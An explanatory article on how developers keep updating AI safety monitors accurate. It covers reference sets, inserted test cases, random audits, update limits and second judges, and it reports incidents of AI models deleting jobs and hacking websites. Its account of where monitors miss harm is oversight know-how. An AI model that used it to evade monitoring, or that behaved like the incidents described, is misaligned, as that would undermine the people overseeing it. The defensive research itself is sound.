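Finally, evolution favoured immune systems that kept enough people alive to have children, which doesn't require catching every intruder. A body can survive many infections that it detects late, because the first few bacteria do little damage and the immune response can catch up. Hofmeyr and Forrest wanted LISYS to tolerate errors in the same way. An attack usually involved many connections, and LISYS needed to notice only some of them. But an AI agent can do all its damage in one action, such as sending a customer database to a stranger, so a monitor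 that waits for ten suspicious actions would raise the alarm too late.

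## What keeps an updating monitor accurate?

Updating a monitor on its own labels fails when nothing outside the monitor corrects its mistakes. Seven safeguards either bring in outside evidence or limit the damage an update can do without it. Some have been tried on AI monitors, while others come from network security and medicine.

| Safeguard | Drift it mainly limits | Where the evidence comes from |
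|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set | Both kinds | AI monitors |
| Old monitor kept running | Both kinds | Borrowed from concept drift research |
| Inserted harmful cases | False tolerance | One small test on an AI monitor |
| Random audits of unflagged cases | False tolerance | AI developers' reviews, and sampling theory |
| Delay and check on new data | False tolerance | Intrusion detection |
| Limits on updates | Both kinds | AI classifiers for single updates, simulated medical software for long series |
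| Second judge for uncertain cases | Both kinds, near the threshold | AI monitors |

### A reference set for every version

A reference set is a fixed collection of labelled cases that the developer never trains on. Every version of the monitor scores the same cases, so changes in traffic can't affect the comparison. For each version, the developer sets the threshold to flag, say, 1% of the harmless cases and then measures recall. Without a fixed false positive rate, a version can seem better just because it flags more cases.

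Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows the difficulty of keeping an updating monitor accurate. It compares two versions of a monitor, both language models that read transcripts of Mythos Preview's work inside the company. The later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Cases | Flagged by earlier version | Flagged by later version |
|---|---|---|
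| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Agents that completed a hidden task on a Linux system | 70% | 93% |
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy a human tester found | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version caught more in most tests, but it also flagged over three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of the gain may therefore come from a lower alarm threshold. Adjusting the later version to flag 0.3% of traffic and measuring recall again would show whether it does.

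Overall recall can rise while a monitor stops flagging one kind of harm, as in the earlier log-deletion example, so the developer should also list the cases whose verdict changed. The set also needs many harmless cases to give a precise estimate of the false positive rate. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 1% will usually flag between 4 and 16 of 1,000 harmless cases (0.4% to 1.6%), but between 80 and 120 of 10,000 (0.8% to 1.2%).

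Reference sets become outdated as attackers find new methods and the correct labels change. The developer can add a dated batch of cases every few months and report each batch separately, so that results on the older cases stay comparable. For a probe, the developer must also run the stored texts through each new model, as Duan did.

A developer who tests 50 versions of a monitor on the same reference set and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reduced a similar risk by setting thresholds on one collection of prompts and measuring errors on another, which contained different kinds of prompt. A second reference set, used only to test the final candidate, would reduce the developer's risk in the same way.

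### Keeping an old monitor running

The developer can also run an old version of the monitor beside the new one and compare their verdicts on live traffic. Cases that only the old version flags may be signs of false tolerance, while those that only the new version flags are either false alarms or harm that the new version has learned to recognise. In the earlier coding-agent example, the two versions would have disagreed on at least 35 of the 50 log deletions.

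For a probe, computing a second score with an earlier version takes one more dot product per token, so most of the added work is human review. The first version the developer trusted is a better choice than last week's. Last week's version is of little use for catching slow drift because it has drifted almost as far as the new one.

However, an old probe becomes outdated when the monitored model changes, and it may then disagree with the newer version for reasons unrelated to harm. The developer has to realign it or refit it on its original labels, after which only the labels stay fixed. An old monitor also can't reveal harm that both versions miss. CDSeer tracks disagreement similarly, though its second classifier is the newer one.

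### Inserting known harm

A developer can measure a monitor's recall in actual use by inserting known harmful cases into the traffic. If the monitor catches 80 of 100, its recall for that kind of case is probably between 71% and 87%. The test can also cover the filters and reviewers that handle the monitor's alarms.

Anthropic tested the second stage of its monitoring, which discards 95% of the first stage's alarms and summarises the most worrying of the rest for researchers. It took five transcripts from an exercise in which staff had written attacks to test its defences, and added them to one day's traffic. Four of the five reached the researchers, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

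Anthropic also says that it regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on recall. The first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but this stage lost both before they reached a researcher. Repeating the insertion test after every filter change would show whether the stage was losing cases more often.

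Inserted test cases can also reveal that a monitor isn't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026. One test case a day in the contractors' traffic would probably have exposed the gap within days.

The measured recall depends heavily on which cases the developer inserts. Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of one collection of conversations chosen for stealth, but only 72% of short passages of reasoning by a model playing a misaligned character. The developer also has to remove the inserted cases before the next update, because those the monitor missed could otherwise enter its training data labeled as harmless.

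### What a random audit can show

Inserted cases cover only harm the developer has thought of. Finding other misses requires reading cases the monitor passed. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had monitored or scored. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, or by other methods that didn't use the models' scores, and found few important misses.

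How reassuring this is depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of unflagged cases is harmful, the chance that n random cases include no harmful ones is

(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of unflagged cases are harmful, the chance of finding no harm in n random ones is about (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged cases and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 misses in a million unflagged cases. If the monitor raised 90 correct alarms over the same period, its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To rule out ten or more misses with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 259,000 of the million cases and find no harm.

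Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that analysts need eight hours to label 0.01% of a day's web data, or about 100 cases out of a million. At that rate, even the 3,000-case audit would take 240 hours.

Serious incidents can be rarer still. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for failing to notice that 141,006 evaluation runs had unintended internet access, and that models had hacked real websites in three incidents. If each incident was a single run, a random audit of 3,000 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one, and reviewers would have had to read about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. The earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

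Reviewers can find more misses by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where a monitor is least certain. For example, if a million unflagged cases contain 100 misses and 80 of them lie in a narrow band below the threshold, a sample from that band would usually find more misses than a sample of the same size from all the unflagged cases.

| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged cases |
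|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Misses | 80 | 20 |
| Cases reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that each reviewed case represents | 10 | 980 |
| Misses found, on average | 8 | 0.02 |

An audit of 3,000 cases spread evenly over the million would find 0.3 misses on average, compared with about eight here. To estimate the total, the developer has to weight each group by its size,

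estimated misses = Σ N_h m_h / n_h

where N_h is the number of cases in group h, n_h is the number reviewed and m_h is the number of misses found. Eight misses in the band and none elsewhere give an estimate of 80. Without the weights, eight misses in 3,000 cases would suggest 2,667 in the million.

This design is weaker against harm that the monitor confidently passes. If reviewers check 1,000 of the other cases and find no misses, that group could still contain up to about 2,940. This bound is much looser than the one the even audit gives for the whole million. A monitor with false tolerance may give log deletions very low scores, which would put them among these other cases. To find them, reviewers need to choose cases by something other than the monitor's score, such as whether the agent touched a log file or whether an older monitor raised an alarm.

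### Checking data before the monitor learns from it

In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a way to check new data before a security detector learns from them. Their method compares the detector's scores on old and new data. If the scores have shifted, it looks for a small set of new cases that accounts for the change. A person labels these cases and removes any real anomalies, and the detector learns from the rest. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old behaviour that is still normal. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a similar selection step in a detector trained on both normal traffic and attacks.

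Han and colleagues compared several update methods on a supercomputer's logs, allowing each the same number of human labels.

| Update | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retrained, with labels for cases near the threshold | 2,238 | 233 |
| Retrained, with labels for cases least like the old data | 1,508 | 552 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 1,491 | 120 |

The third method cut false alarms by more than a third but missed four times as many anomalies, even though people had labelled its new data. Correct labels therefore aren't enough to keep a monitor accurate if the labelled cases are a poor sample of the new behaviour.

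The researchers also tried their method on equipment that controls part of China's power grid. On one device, the detector raised 68 false alarms in the first week and 3,071 in the ninth, after a system update had changed the order in which the device's services started. In week 18, the detector raised 3,103 false alarms if it had not been updated and 98 if it had been updated in week 9. For another device, an operator needed about half an hour to label roughly 200 log entries. Nobody knew which real attacks, if any, the logs contained, so the test doesn't show whether the detector also began to miss attacks.

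A delay gives people time to find harmful cases before they enter the training data, but its length is hard to choose. The 24-hour delay Kloft and Laskov suggested would not have kept out the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. A 90-day delay would have kept it out, but would have caused thousands more false alarms on the power-grid device. One compromise is to train the monitor promptly on cases a person has checked and hold back everything else for months.

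### Limits on one update and on all updates

Small losses can add up even if every update passes a test. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this with diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the software correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

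In one simulation, each proposed version lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated with each version. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 approved updates, both would be 12.5 points lower, although no single update had broken the approval rule. Researchers who test new drugs call this bio-creep. It happened consistently when the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version.

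If each proposal is compared only with the first version, an update can erase a ten-point improvement and still pass. This rule did worst in a second simulation, in which proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and by limiting the chance of error over a long series of tests.

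These margins are far too wide for most AI monitors, because a five-point loss in specificity would raise a 1% false positive rate to 6%. Sandoval and Topcu's five-point limit for an AI safety classifier would also let losses build up over successive updates, unless the developer also limited the total loss. However, the simulations that produced bio-creep kept the patient population constant. Feng and colleagues warn that such rules become unreliable when the ranking of versions keeps changing with the data.

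An anomaly detector needs a limit on how far its baseline may move in total. In the earlier example, an agent went from reading 100 customer records per task to 300 in steps so small that a limit on single updates would have changed nothing. A total limit of 20 records would have held the baseline at 120, and the detector would have raised an alarm once the agent read more than 150. However, a legitimate change of the same size would also raise alarms until a person approved a new baseline.

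### A second judge for uncertain cases

A slower, more expensive monitor can check the cases where a probe's score is inconclusive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe's score is used alone when it is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the roughly 8% of prompts in between. The combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model could improve the result even when it was less accurate than the probe.

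The second judge can correct false alarms and misses near the threshold, and its verdicts can supply labels for the next update. But the judge never receives harmful cases that the probe confidently passes. The Gemini researchers also found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to them. Sending the judge a small random sample of low-scoring cases would help detect false tolerance, though with the same limits as any random audit.

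The judge can change as well. Anthropic's transcript monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and on Opus 4.8 by August, according to the blog rud.is (2026). So a developer has to test each new judge on the reference set, as it would a new probe.

### What developers do when the model changes

Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning run, however small, and spot-checking them after quantization. AI companies have disclosed parts of such a routine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured how often a new set of classifiers, which begins with a linear probe, refused requests during its first week on live traffic. The refusal rate can reveal a jump in false alarms but not a fall in recall.

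In August 2026, Anthropic said that some high-risk training would stay paused until it had deployed an updated classifier to monitor that training. This delays the model but avoids running a changing model with an unsuitable monitor.

OpenAI tested its safeguards on a past incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. A replayed incident is a useful addition to a reference set, but it tests only one kind of attack, which the developer already understands.

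A monitor needs retesting even when it raises fewer alarms, because it may be missing more misbehaviour. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview. But Astra also has lower monitorability than Sol, according to OpenAI's system card, meaning that a monitor can detect its misbehaviour less easily. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80. If Astra then receives 40 correct flags, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 40%. Labelled examples of Astra's misbehaviour would help distinguish these cases.

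### A worked update cycle

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company fine-tunes a coding agent with a small adapter and uses one probe to detect harmful actions. Its reference set has 500 harmful cases (100 of each of five kinds) and 20,000 harmless ones. The company uses half of the harmless cases to set thresholds and the other half to check them. At a 1% false positive rate, the current probe has 80% recall, and the best version the company ever approved had 82%.

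Before testing anything, the company writes down its conditions for a new version:

- Recall at a 1% false positive rate may be at most two points below the version in use and at most three points below any approved version.
- The number of cases caught may not fall by more than ten for any one kind of harm.
- The false positive rate on the second half of the harmless cases may not exceed 1.3%.

The company then runs the whole set through the fine-tuned model and tries the cheapest repair first.

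| Version | Recall at 1% false positives | Log deletions caught, of 100 | False positive rate at its threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in use, old model | 80% | 78 | 1.0% | |
| Same probe and threshold, new model | 69% | 60 | 3.2% | Reject |
| Realigned, with a new threshold | 78% | 75 | 1.1% | Reject |
| Refitted on original labels and checked recent cases | 82% | 59 | 1.0% | Reject |
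| Refitted again with more examples of log deletion | 81% | 79 | 1.1% | Try on live traffic |

The realigned probe is two points below the version in use but four points below the best approved version, so it exceeds the limit on total loss. The first refitted probe has the highest recall overall but catches 19 fewer log deletions. The recent cases include many harmless clean-ups of old logs, so the company adds 200 newly labelled malicious deletions, none from the reference set, and refits the probe.

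The final candidate and the new model then handle a million cases over a week, while other customers stay on the old model and probe. The company inserts 200 fresh harmful cases and requires the probe to catch at least 150, and it catches 158.

The rejected realigned probe runs alongside the new probe as the older monitor. Over the week, each probe flags about 2,500 cases that the other passes, and reviewers read 200 from each group. They find two harmful cases that only the older probe flagged, which suggests about 25 for the whole week, and four that only the new one flagged. These counts are too small to show which probe is better, so the reviewers check whether the two cases the new probe missed are of the same kind, which would be a reason to stop, and find that they are not.

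Reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases. If 1,000 of the week's cases are harmful, the new probe misses about 190 of them, and the reviewers will most likely find one or none of those. The company uses this audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of harm, not to estimate recall.

The new probe passes, and the company releases it with the new model. It keeps the week's unchecked traffic out of the training data for three months. If the new probe had failed, the company would have had to withdraw the new model too, because the old probe flags 3.2% of harmless cases on that model.
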